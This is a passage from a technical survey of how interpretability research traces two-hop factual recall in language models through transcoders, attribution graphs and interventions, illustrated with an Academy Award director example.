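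The 37 percent figure may also overstate how often the direct route operates. Patchscopes can complete a lookup that the original run had not finished, and in shallow layers it can produce common names by chance, which could make a popular answer seem to appear early. When the researchers recalculated their averages without unlikely readings, they still found the inversion on four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, but by less than a layer. They also selected questions by whether the model knew each separate fact, which doesn't exclude questions where the model has memorised a link between the head and the answer. On those questions, the answer would appear early.

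Models trained on multi-hop questions do show a clear order, as in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. In the second paper, the bridge was in place by layer 5. *Layer-Order Inversion* argues, however, that training on such questions may create an order that ordinary pretraining doesn't. It also cites earlier work in which models could still answer some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the first fact. In the running example, such a model would no longer know which film won at the 91st ceremony but would still answer Farrelly.

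### What each account predicts for a film question

If the model uses only the ordered route, *Green Book* should appear at "Awards" before Farrelly appears at "is" on nearly every question it answers correctly. Replacing the film with *Parasite* at "Awards" should change the answer only if the replacement comes early enough. The model should fail most often on ceremonies whose winners it identifies only after many layers, even if it can recall who directed those films. Back-patching should help on exactly those ceremonies.

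If a direct route also contributes, Farrelly should sometimes appear first, especially in weaker models. Replacing the film should then have only a partial effect, and the effect should be largest at ceremonies like the 62nd, where the winning film's director was not nominated. *Back Attention* also predicts that the model will often mistakenly name the film when the question asks for its director.

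Recording which name appears first can't distinguish these accounts, because a decodable name may have no effect on the answer. Replacing the film on every question can't fully distinguish them either, since a model could use the direct route for some ceremonies and the ordered route for others. The most informative test would combine the two measurements by finding the ceremonies for which the director appears before the film, then replacing the film in an early layer on those ceremonies alone. If the answer changes to the new film's director as often as it does on the other ceremonies, the model was using the film even though the director appeared first. If the original director remains the top answer, the model was reaching him by another route. Comparing the depths at which replacing the film and replacing the director work would also show how many layers the model has for the second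 lookup. None of these studies combined the two measurements, on films or any other subject.

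## How circuit tracing builds a graph of one answer

A readout can find *Green Book* at "Awards" and Farrelly at "is" without showing whether the first contributed to the second. *Circuit tracing* maps such contributions for a single prompt in an *attribution graph*, a graph of which internal features influenced other features and the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing*, using a small 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper's examples cover acronyms, sums and an athlete's sport, so the film graph below is an illustration with invented numbers.

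### Replacing the MLPs with readable features

Single neurons make poor units for the graph because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. A model probably represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers instead train a *transcoder*, a substitute for an MLP layer, to give the same output as the layer from the same input. A transcoder has a very large number of units called *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. One feature might respond to Oscar ceremonies and another to *Green Book*.

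Each feature reads the residual stream x at its own layer ℓ and computes an activation z:

z^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. In the *cross-layer transcoder* that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer's MLP and of every later one. The reconstructed output of the MLP at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all the layers up to that point:

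m̂^ℓ = Σ_(ℓ′ ≤ ℓ) W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) z^ℓ′

Training minimises the squared difference between m̂ and the true MLP output, plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 percent.

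Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*, which keeps the original attention layers. In the 18-layer case, its top prediction matched the original's on half of the test passages, which included only those where the original model was right but less than 80 percent confident. Small errors build up from layer to layer, so the replacement model isn't accurate enough to explain a particular answer.

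### Making the substitute reproduce one answer

Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each transcoder's output and the true MLP output at every position, and add that difference back as a constant *error term*. They also freeze the attention patterns, meaning how much each position attends to each earlier one, and the denominators the model uses to rescale its vectors, at their values from the original run. The local replacement model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

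Freezing attention and rescaling makes the direct effect of one feature on another simple to calculate. The steps between them only multiply by constants and add, so a feature that is twice as active has twice the direct effect.

### Adding up the routes to an answer

The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest next tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t measures the source's direct effect, leaving out anything that passes through another feature. For two features,

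A(s→t) = z_s × w(s→t), where w(s→t) = Σ_(ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t) d_s^ℓ · J^ℓ · e_t

Here z_s is the source's activation, d_s^ℓ is the vector the source writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the vector the target uses to read the residual stream. The matrix J^ℓ maps what the source writes at layer ℓ to the target's position and layer, through the frozen attention heads and the residual stream. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold.

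Suppose a feature for the 91st ceremony has an activation of 4, and that it is the only input to a *Green Book* feature.

| Edge | Source activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91st ceremony → *Green Book* | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| *Green Book* → "Farrelly" | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 91st ceremony → "Farrelly" | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

The film feature receives 6, which is above its threshold, so its activation is 6. Farrelly's score is 3 + 1 = 4, and three quarters of it comes through the film feature. If the ceremony feature adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to Cuarón's score, Farrelly outscores him only because of the film route. In a model that relied entirely on a shortcut, Farrelly's score would come from the direct edge or from a route through another feature, such as one for people who received Best Picture. A real graph would have many more nodes, including some for the word "director".

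### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the output, counting indirect routes. They ignore the sign of each edge, scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1, and sum the strength of all paths:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

In the example, the film supplies 0.75 of Farrelly's input and the ceremony supplies 0.25 directly. The ceremony also supplies all of the film's input, so the ceremony's total influence on Farrelly is 0.25 + 0.75 × 1 = 1. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. On one acronym prompt, the default left 55 nodes, while a threshold of 95 percent left 236.

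Researchers then group features that play the same role into *supernodes*. The graph for the acronym prompt, about a fictional National Digital Analytics Group, had three features for the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers treated them as one because only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym. In a film graph, a *Green Book* supernode might combine a feature for the title with others for its cast and its awards. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand because none of the automatic clustering methods they tried produced all the groupings they needed.

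### Cross-layer and single-layer transcoders

A *single-layer transcoder* predicts only the output of its own layer's MLP, so the edge formula has one term instead of a sum. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines the edge weight as the product of the source's output vector, the frozen matrix and the target's input vector.

Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer and single-layer transcoders on the 18-layer model, with 10 million features each. On a prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with single-layer ones. On another prompt, they could trace 61 percent of the influence on the output back to the prompt's words with cross-layer transcoders and 37 percent with single-layer ones. The rest came from error terms.

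The shorter paths in a cross-layer graph can make it harder to study the timing of two lookups. On a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country, the single-layer graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph reduced this chain to features in layer 1 and hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened one another. A cross-layer graph might likewise show *Green Book* only at the layer where it first appears, even if later layers had to strengthen it before the model could use it.

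Cross-layer transcoders also need far more parameters. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one on an Nvidia H100 chip would take about 210 hours for a transcoder with 2 million features on Google's Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,844 hours for one with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open library for researchers who already have transcoders. Given a prompt, it computes the direct effects between tokens, features, error terms and up to ten likely next tokens. It can also prune the resulting graph, display it for labelling and run interventions. It can trace the difference between two tokens' scores, which would suit a comparison of Farrelly with Cuarón because anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. The library works with models of up to 14 billion parameters. Cross-layer transcoders are available for Gemma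 2 2B and a 1B Llama model, and single-layer transcoders for these and for Qwen 3 models. On the website Neuronpedia, users can trace Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B without writing code.

### What the graph leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues note that their transcoders are too small to have a feature for every concept a model may represent, so a film's contribution can end up in an error term. If the example had no *Green Book* feature, 3 of Farrelly's 4 points would come from an error term. Error terms have no incoming edges, so the graph would lose the link between the film and the ceremony and show only the direct route from ceremony to director. A composed answer could then look like a shortcut. This risk is probably greatest for obscure winners. In one extreme case, a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

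Pruning can also remove a node that matters, and some features are never traced. To save memory, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced only the 7,500 most influential features for each prompt. Graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can be part of the explanation. If identifying *Green Book* suppressed a feature for *Roma*, the *Roma* feature would not appear in the graph. One remedy is to compare two prompts and add any feature that is active on only one of them.

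The graph's biggest gap is that it doesn't explain attention patterns. It can show that information about the film moved from "Awards" to "is", but because the attention pattern is frozen, it can't show why "is" attended to "Awards". Sometimes that is the main thing to explain. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to the letter B in the list of options, but didn't show how the model determined that B was correct.

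### Explaining where attention looks

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this gap in July 2025. An attention head decides where to look by scoring pairs of positions. Each score multiplies the vector at the position that is looking (the *query*) by a fixed matrix and then by the vector at the position it may look at (the *key*). If each vector is a sum of features, with activations z and directions v, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

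score = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ zⱼ (vᵢ · W_QK · vⱼ) + bias and error terms

where i runs over the query's features and j over the key's. On the film question, the largest term might pair a "director wanted" feature at "is" with a *Green Book* feature at "Awards". That would show that the model used the film to decide where to look.

They also needed to know which heads carried each edge. With transcoders, the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They switched to *sparse autoencoders*, which break down the residual stream itself at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. The contribution of head h to an edge is then

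z_s z_t (v_t · O_h V_h v_s) × attention_h(p_s, p_t)

where O_h V_h describes what the head copies and the last factor is how strongly it attends from the target's position to the source's. The price is that effects passing through the MLPs are no longer linear, so the graph may hold only very close to the prompt that produced it.

The researchers tested this on a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The older graph showed only that the model copied "Sally" from earlier in the text. The new analysis found that the copying heads looked for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features only in the computation that determines where those heads attend, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They had to intervene on 3 to 10 percent of all heads, they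 think because other heads compensate when some stop attending.

When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and others if they clashed. Haiku didn't seem to recall the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. So a model may not use the two-step procedure that seems natural to a person, although this task only involved checking a fact, whereas film questions require supplying one.

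The method explains a head's scores but not how competition between positions turns them into attention, so researchers still have to look by hand for reasons a head did *not* attend somewhere. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model itself by training it for sparse attention. On ten graphs, the retrained model needed 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90 percent of the effects. Those graphs explain the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

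### Testing a graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the substitute model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that matching outputs don't prove that the original model works the same way, since two different mechanisms can give identical outputs in every test. An intervention gives partly independent evidence. The features come from the transcoder, but researchers observe the effect in the original model's output, and a misleading graph would tend to predict effects that don't occur.

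To suppress or amplify a feature, researchers multiply its activation by a chosen factor and change the original MLP outputs to match. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so adding its effect at each one could count it twice. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate the altered MLP outputs once, hold them fixed over a chosen range of layers, and let the later layers respond. This method, which they call *constrained patching*, also keeps attention patterns frozen.

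In the film example, a factor of 0 removes the film's 3 points and leaves Farrelly with 1, so the graph predicts that the model will answer Cuarón, who has 2. A factor of 2 raises Farrelly to 7, and a factor of −1 lowers him to −2. In practice, researchers often need negative factors to change the model's answer, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism. Hanna and colleagues used −4 on the Texas features in a question about Dallas.

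Suppressing the ceremony features would almost certainly lower the activation of the *Green Book* features, because the edge between them measures a linear effect through frozen attention. The more informative test is whether that drop also changes Farrelly's score.

Ameisen and colleagues used interventions in this way on the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The graph had one route from "plays" and "sport" that raised the scores of sports in general, and another from Jordan's name that favoured basketball. Suppressing either group of features greatly lowered the score for "basketball" but had much less effect on the other group, so the two routes run in parallel. If the model composes its answer to the film question, suppressing the ceremony features should weaken the film features and, through them, the director.

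Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Agreement was reasonably good a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers later. This matters for two-hop questions because the bridge and the answer often appear several layers apart. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect, so their tests are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

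### Labelling supernodes automatically

Labelling one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini instead. For each feature in a Gemma 2 2B graph, the model wrote a description from five texts that activate the feature and from the words the feature promotes or suppresses. It then grouped the 50 most influential features, assigned the rest in batches of 50, and merged or dropped groups. This cost 3 to 6 cents for a graph of about 80 nodes and 61 cents for one of about 585.

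They scored the groups on 15 graphs that people had already labelled. In *feature detection*, a language model receives a description of the group and has to pick the group's one member from ten features. In *text detection*, it has to pick the five texts out of ten that activate the group's features.

| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 66.6% | 81.8% |
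| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Chance | 10% | 50% |

The fairest comparison uses the top 50 or 100 features, which gave groups of about the same size as the human ones. The pipeline's groups clearly did better than the human groups on feature detection and matched them on text detection. Feature detection may favour the pipeline, because GPT-5 mini formed its groups from written descriptions and the test involves choosing the description that fits, whereas a person may group features because they have similar effects in the graph.

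A high score also doesn't mean that the groups show how the model works. On about 200 addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 supernodes had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most were named after digits or other symbols in the prompt. In a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups still scored 87 percent on feature detection. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent. Finding the bridge is easier because it only requires recognising a name. The pipeline produced a supernode for the bridge in 97 of 100 questions about capitals.

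Other automatic methods use more than descriptions. *ADAG* (2026) clusters neurons by their attribution patterns, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts.

Patel and colleagues also labelled graphs for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, and one of the two they singled out as interesting is about a film award. In the prompt, *La Maison en Petits Cubes* won the Academy Award for "Best", and the model continues with "Animated". The most likely continuations were all award categories, and the graph had a supernode for each, including animation and documentary. This suggests the model considers several categories in parallel. But the prompt names the film, so the model needs only one fact about it, and the graph doesn't show how a model would find a film the prompt doesn't name.

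## What circuit tracing shows about two-hop questions

Researchers have most often traced a two-hop question about a state capital. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". The head entity is Dallas, the bridge entity is Texas and the answer entity is Austin. They found evidence that Haiku had both composed the two facts and memorised the completion from a similar sentence in its training text.

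### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and groups the influential features into supernodes by hand. Some supernodes stand for words in the prompt, such as "Dallas" and "capital". Another stands for Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. Two more, "say a capital" and "say Austin", stand for what the model is about to write.

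In the graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, while the "capital" features separately activate "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" features both raise the score of "Austin". A shortcut also goes from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas. If Haiku treats the running example the same way, its ceremony features should activate *Green Book* features, and its "director" features should activate something like "say a director". The *Green Book* and "say a director" features should then both raise Farrelly's score. A shortcut would link the ceremony directly to Farrelly.

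Lindsey and colleagues settled the labels and groups first, then tested the graph on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left Texas mostly unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital. The model therefore processes the two parts of the question separately and combines them late, as the graph predicted.

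The researchers tested the bridge most directly by replacing it. They traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph that ran through California to Sacramento. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Other replacements also changed the answer, although the researchers had to inject the new features more strongly when these did not represent a US state. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit the prompt had set up.

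If Haiku had used only the shortcut, replacing Texas would have left Austin as the answer, so the swap is good evidence that the route through the state can determine the model's answer. The swap doesn't measure how much that route contributes on an unmodified prompt, because the researchers chose how strongly to suppress one state and inject the other. A strong enough injection could overwhelm a shortcut that normally supplies a large part of Austin's score.

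Some of the other checks are weaker than they look because constrained patching forces features in the layers that the researchers hold fixed to respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases come from that quarter. The Dallas graph shows that Haiku composes facts on one prompt, but not how often it does so.

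### The same swap in a small open model

Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Over layers 16 to 21, they multiplied the Texas features at the position of "Dallas" by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. The table shows the model's probabilities for the next word after "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in".

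| Next word | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | below 3.6% | 30.3% |
| San | below 3.6% | 11.2% |
| not | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| the | 5.3% | 4.1% |

The probability of "not" didn't change, so it can serve as a baseline. Austin went from nearly six times as likely as "not" to about equally likely. It was still the third most likely word, even though the researchers had pushed the Texas features well below zero. The shortcut could explain this, since Dallas was still in the prompt and could raise Austin's probability directly. Alternatively, the researchers may have missed some of the features that represent Texas, in which case Austin's remaining probability would come from the bridge.

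There is independent evidence that Gemma 2 2B has such a shortcut. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report a graph for the same wording in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a 2025 review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. In that graph, the model activated Texas features and then "say Austin" features, and other paths ran directly from Dallas to Austin.

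The wording also shows that the first hop requires little here. "Dallas" comes before "capital", so the model can't know that the question is about a capital when it reads the city's name. Any Texas features at that position come from reading "Dallas", much as athletes' names triggered recall of their sports in the Google DeepMind study. A ceremony number would have to trigger recall of its Best Picture winner in the same way, and "91st Academy Awards" is a far rarer phrase than "Dallas".

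### A hundred capital questions

A single prompt can be unrepresentative, so Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions of the same type. The bridge was a US state in half of them and a country in the other half. They traced each question in Gemma 2 2B, kept only the 40 to 80 most influential features, and had GPT-5 mini group them. In 97 of the 100 graphs, the pipeline produced a supernode for the bridge. In two of the other three, people found features for the bridge that GPT-5 mini had failed to group. They found none in the third.

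The researchers then changed the strength of the bridge supernode. Setting its features to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling them raised it, both for questions the model had answered correctly and for those it had got wrong. The results for the questions it got wrong suggest that the model had often found the right state or country but represented it too weakly. That fits one explanation of why back-patching repairs wrong answers, which is that it strengthens weak representations.

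These interventions are gentler than the swaps because multiplying features by 0 or 2 keeps them closer to values they might take on ordinary text. They also test for a smaller effect, since the right answer can become more probable without becoming the model's top choice.

The figure of 97 is high partly because of how the researchers looked for bridge supernodes. GPT-5 mini could see the prompt and the model's three most likely next words while it grouped the features. The researchers told it to name groups only from the feature descriptions, but anyone who reads "Dallas" and "Austin" will expect Texas. The interventions guard against wrong labels, but they don't show that the bridge is necessary, because a model with a working shortcut would also become less confident when it lost the bridge. Finding a bridge supernode in almost every graph also doesn't mean that the model answered almost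 every question by composition.

### Circuits made of the model's own neurons

All of these graphs depend on transcoders and so contain error terms. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits through the model's own MLP neurons instead. Their approach goes against the common view that single neurons make poor units of analysis.

They made two changes to earlier attempts. They measured each neuron inside the MLP, before the layer compresses its results and adds them to the residual stream, and this made circuits about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP's outputs. They also used an attribution method called RelP, which scores a neuron v on an input x as

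Attr(v) = v(x) · ∂m/∂v

where m is the output the researchers want to explain, such as a word's score. They take the derivative through a version of the model whose nonlinear steps they have replaced with linear approximations, so that one backward pass scores every neuron.

To check a circuit C, they set every neuron outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's behaviour survived:

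faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every neuron set to its average value, so a perfect circuit scores 1. On a subject-verb agreement test, a circuit of about 200 neurons scored close to 1. Capital questions are harder, and the agreement result doesn't show how complete the capital circuits are.

The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 two-hop questions like the Dallas one. On the Dallas question, RelP picked out 257 neurons. The researchers hand-picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups.

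| Group | Neurons | Layers (0 to 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 |

Arora and colleagues call it striking that their neuron groups match the supernodes from Haiku, because both the model and the units are different. The match is less striking given that they knew Haiku's supernodes and picked the neurons by their descriptions. The layers are better evidence because the researchers didn't choose them. A Texas neuron appears at layer 6 and the "say Austin" neurons appear only at the end of the network, which is the order that composition requires.

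The researchers also multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state.

One neuron in layer 23 had a surprisingly large effect. It belongs to the "say a capital" group and responds to the word "is" in text about state capitals. The researchers varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on all 50 questions. For most of them, this could flip the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". So the bridge is a possible answer at the end of the prompt, and a small part of the network helps keep the model from giving it. *Back Attention* found the same competition in the errors of Llama 2 7B, which often gave the bridge instead of the answer.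 In the running example, the equivalent mistake is to reply "Green Book".

The neurons also make it hard to separate the shortcut from the route through the bridge. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. A path from these neurons to "Austin" would count as a direct path from Dallas, although a neuron that responds to Texan places already represents much of what "Texas" means. How much of an answer researchers attribute to a shortcut therefore depends partly on how they label such units. Award questions would raise the same difficulty, because a feature that responds to the 2019 awards season might or might not count as representing *Green Book*.

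### Adding partial answers together

In Haiku's graph, the Texas features raise the score of Austin, and presumably of other things to do with Texas, while the "say a capital" features raise the scores of capital cities in general. Austin scores highest because both groups raise its score, so the second hop doesn't look like a search for a stored entry called "capital of Texas". The "say a capital" features resemble the relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues found for single facts.

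If films work this way, a *Green Book* feature would raise Farrelly's score along with those of the film's stars, Viggo Mortensen and Mahershala Ali. A "say a director" feature would raise the scores of Farrelly, Spielberg, Cuarón and many other directors. Only Farrelly would gain from both. If the *Green Book* feature were weak, the model would tend to name a more famous director, and if the "say a director" feature were weak, it would tend to name an actor or the film. Composition could fail in either way even if the model had found the film.

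Other tasks show more clearly that models sum rough guesses. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe work by the company Goodfire on GPT-2, using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be greater than 11. No single feature computed the answer. Some fired only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and these promoted larger numbers. Others promoted large numbers whatever the first year was. One promoted even numbers after an odd input, which doesn't help.

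For addition, attribution graphs have instead shown what the reviewers call lookup table features, each covering particular combinations of inputs. The reviewers doubt that this reflects how the model adds. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, and a transcoder can break such a smooth structure into many separate features. A graph can therefore make a calculation look like a table of memorised cases. The reviewers don't apply this warning to facts about capitals, where it may matter less because capitals really are a list of separate facts. It would matter more for converting a ceremony number to a year, which a model might do by arithmetic.

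The reviewers also describe each graph as an "execution trace". A graph can show the steps that led to Austin on one prompt, but it can't directly show how the model stores facts in general. The reviewers list it as an open question whether models store a fact in one place or repeat it across several layers. The account of late bridges depends on the answer, because a model that finds the bridge late could still look up the second fact if later layers held a copy of it.

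### Books, products and paintings

The closest circuit-tracing work to film questions is Birardi and Paulo (2026), *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, a newer version of the probe-prompting work mentioned earlier. They traced Gemma 2 2B on four kinds of two-hop question. One went from a character through a book to its author, the same form as a question that goes from a character through a film to its director.

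For each pair of questions, the experiment suppressed the features linked to one entity and amplified those linked to the other. An intervention succeeded if the model's continuation contained the first token of the other question's answer. The controls used random features from the same layers and the most influential features regardless of meaning.

| Question | Pairs | Labelled features | Both controls |
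|---|---|---|---|
| City → state → capital | 2,450 | 72.8% | below 5% |
| Character → book → author | 90 | 77.8% | below 5% |
| Product → company → founder | 132 | 41.7% | below 8% |
| Painting → painter → first name | 90 | 18.9% | below 8% |

The controls show that pushing hard on just any set of important features does not redirect the answer. Birardi and Paulo also let the model recompute its attention, so their successful swaps are stronger evidence than swaps made with attention frozen. On capital questions, their automatic feature groups did about as well as human-labelled ones. With Dallas as the target, the automatic groups changed the answer to Austin for 40 of the other 49 states, and the human-labelled groups did so for 38.

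The success rates don't isolate the effect of the bridge, though. Each question had three sets of features, for the head entity, the bridge and the answer. The researchers tried all seven combinations of these sets and counted a pair as a success if any combination worked. Amplifying the features for an author's name will often produce that name even if the features for the book are unchanged. They amplified features by a factor of 20 by default and searched for a better factor when that failed. A test of the bridge alone would change only the bridge features and check whether the model gives the answer that follows from the new bridge.

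The book questions are also among the most open to shortcuts, even though books are the domain closest to films. Characters' names appear so often with their authors' names that a model can get from Sherlock Holmes to Arthur Conan Doyle without identifying a particular book. Yang and colleagues excluded relations of this kind from SOCRATES for that reason. A model may likewise go straight from Dominick Cobb to Christopher Nolan.

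The researchers also rarely managed to redirect the model to the capitals of Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska, probably because Gemma 2 2B gives those capitals low scores even on an ordinary prompt. Obscure directors would probably cause the same problem, so a swap on an early ceremony might fail only because the model gives the director's name a low score to begin with.

### An Academy Award graph that isn't a two-hop chain

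Patel and colleagues' graph for *La Maison en Petits Cubes*, described earlier, is one of the few that concern a film award. GPT-5.4 rated how interesting 1,000 graphs were, and Patel and colleagues read the top ten and picked two, including this one. The traced model's top prediction was "Animated", and the supernodes for animation, documentary and movies each favoured a different award category.

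These supernodes represent competing answers, so strengthening the documentary features should make "Documentary" more likely and "Animated" less likely. None of the reported supernodes represents an unnamed entity that leads to the answer. In the Dallas graph, Texas is such an entity. It activates "say Austin", so strengthening Texas makes Austin more likely.

The prompt names the film, so the model doesn't need a hidden intermediate step to answer. It might first recall that the film is animated and then choose the similarly worded category, but it could also link the film directly to the award, since the film won the Academy Award for Best Animated Short Film. To make this a two-hop question, a researcher would have to describe the film by its award and ask who directed it (Kunio Katō).

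Patel and colleagues' other graph comes closer to showing an unnamed intermediate. The model continues the passage "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active even though the passage mentions no water, and when the model kept writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". The model seems to have represented a river before naming one, but it was planning a phrase and didn't need to look up a second fact about the river.

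### Facts that depend on the year

The first hop of an award question usually depends on a date. In "Who won Best Picture at the 91st ceremony?", as in "Who won the league in 2022?", the relation stays the same and the answer changes each year. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, traced facts of this kind in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 4B, with most of the analysis on Gemma. They used up to 20 questions each about sport, politics and culture for the years 2020 to 2024.

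They looked only at features that were active on the year in the prompt, such as "2020" in "In 2020 …", and compared the graphs to see which features recurred. If N_i is the set of features in graph i, the features common to year y and those common to all years are

C_y = ∩ N_i over the graphs for year y, and C_t = ∩ N_i over all graphs

The features in C_t, which the researchers call common temporal, respond to things like four-digit years that begin with 20. In Gemma, they lie in layers 4 to 7. The features in C_y respond to one particular year. Some of these, the *chrono-semantic* features, link a year to what was happening at the time. One in layer 7 responds to language about the coronavirus pandemic, and one in layer 4 responds to names of politicians and celebrities.

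The researchers found that features for generic years, specific years and meanings overlapped in the same layers. They concluded that the model processes them in parallel, not in that order as they had expected. When they tested Gemma on people, places and events from particular years, the chrono-semantic features responded to those from their own period and stayed inactive on words with no link to it. Qwen3 4B behaved similarly, and Llama 3.2 1B much less so.

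To test whether the common temporal features matter, they suppressed all 31 of them in Gemma. They compared the probability of the answer for the stated year with that of a *relative* answer, one that would suit a question about who won most recently. For 2020, the relative answer was 5.2 percentage points less likely before the suppression and 3.6 points more likely after it. After the suppression, it was more likely in every year they tested. Suppressing 31 random features instead left the gap almost unchanged, at 5.0 points. Suppressing the temporal features also shrank the gap between the stated-year answer and a third type, which ignores time altogether, almost to zero but didn't reverse it.

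For an award question, this suggests that a model with a weak sense of the year would tend to name a more recent winner. In the running example, the first hop would then give a later film, and the second hop could work correctly but still give the wrong director. The chrono-semantic features might also allow a shortcut. If a year makes people who were prominent at the time more likely answers, 2020 could favour Bong Joon Ho without any representation of *Parasite*. Govindan and colleagues didn't test this, and a feature for celebrities in general would only weakly favour any one director.

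The study describes how the model represents the year in much more detail than how it finds the winner. In a prompt that begins "In 2020", the year comes before the rest of the question, so the features on that token can't yet include the answer. The lookup must happen at later positions, which the researchers filtered out. The study also covers only one hop, from the year to the winner.

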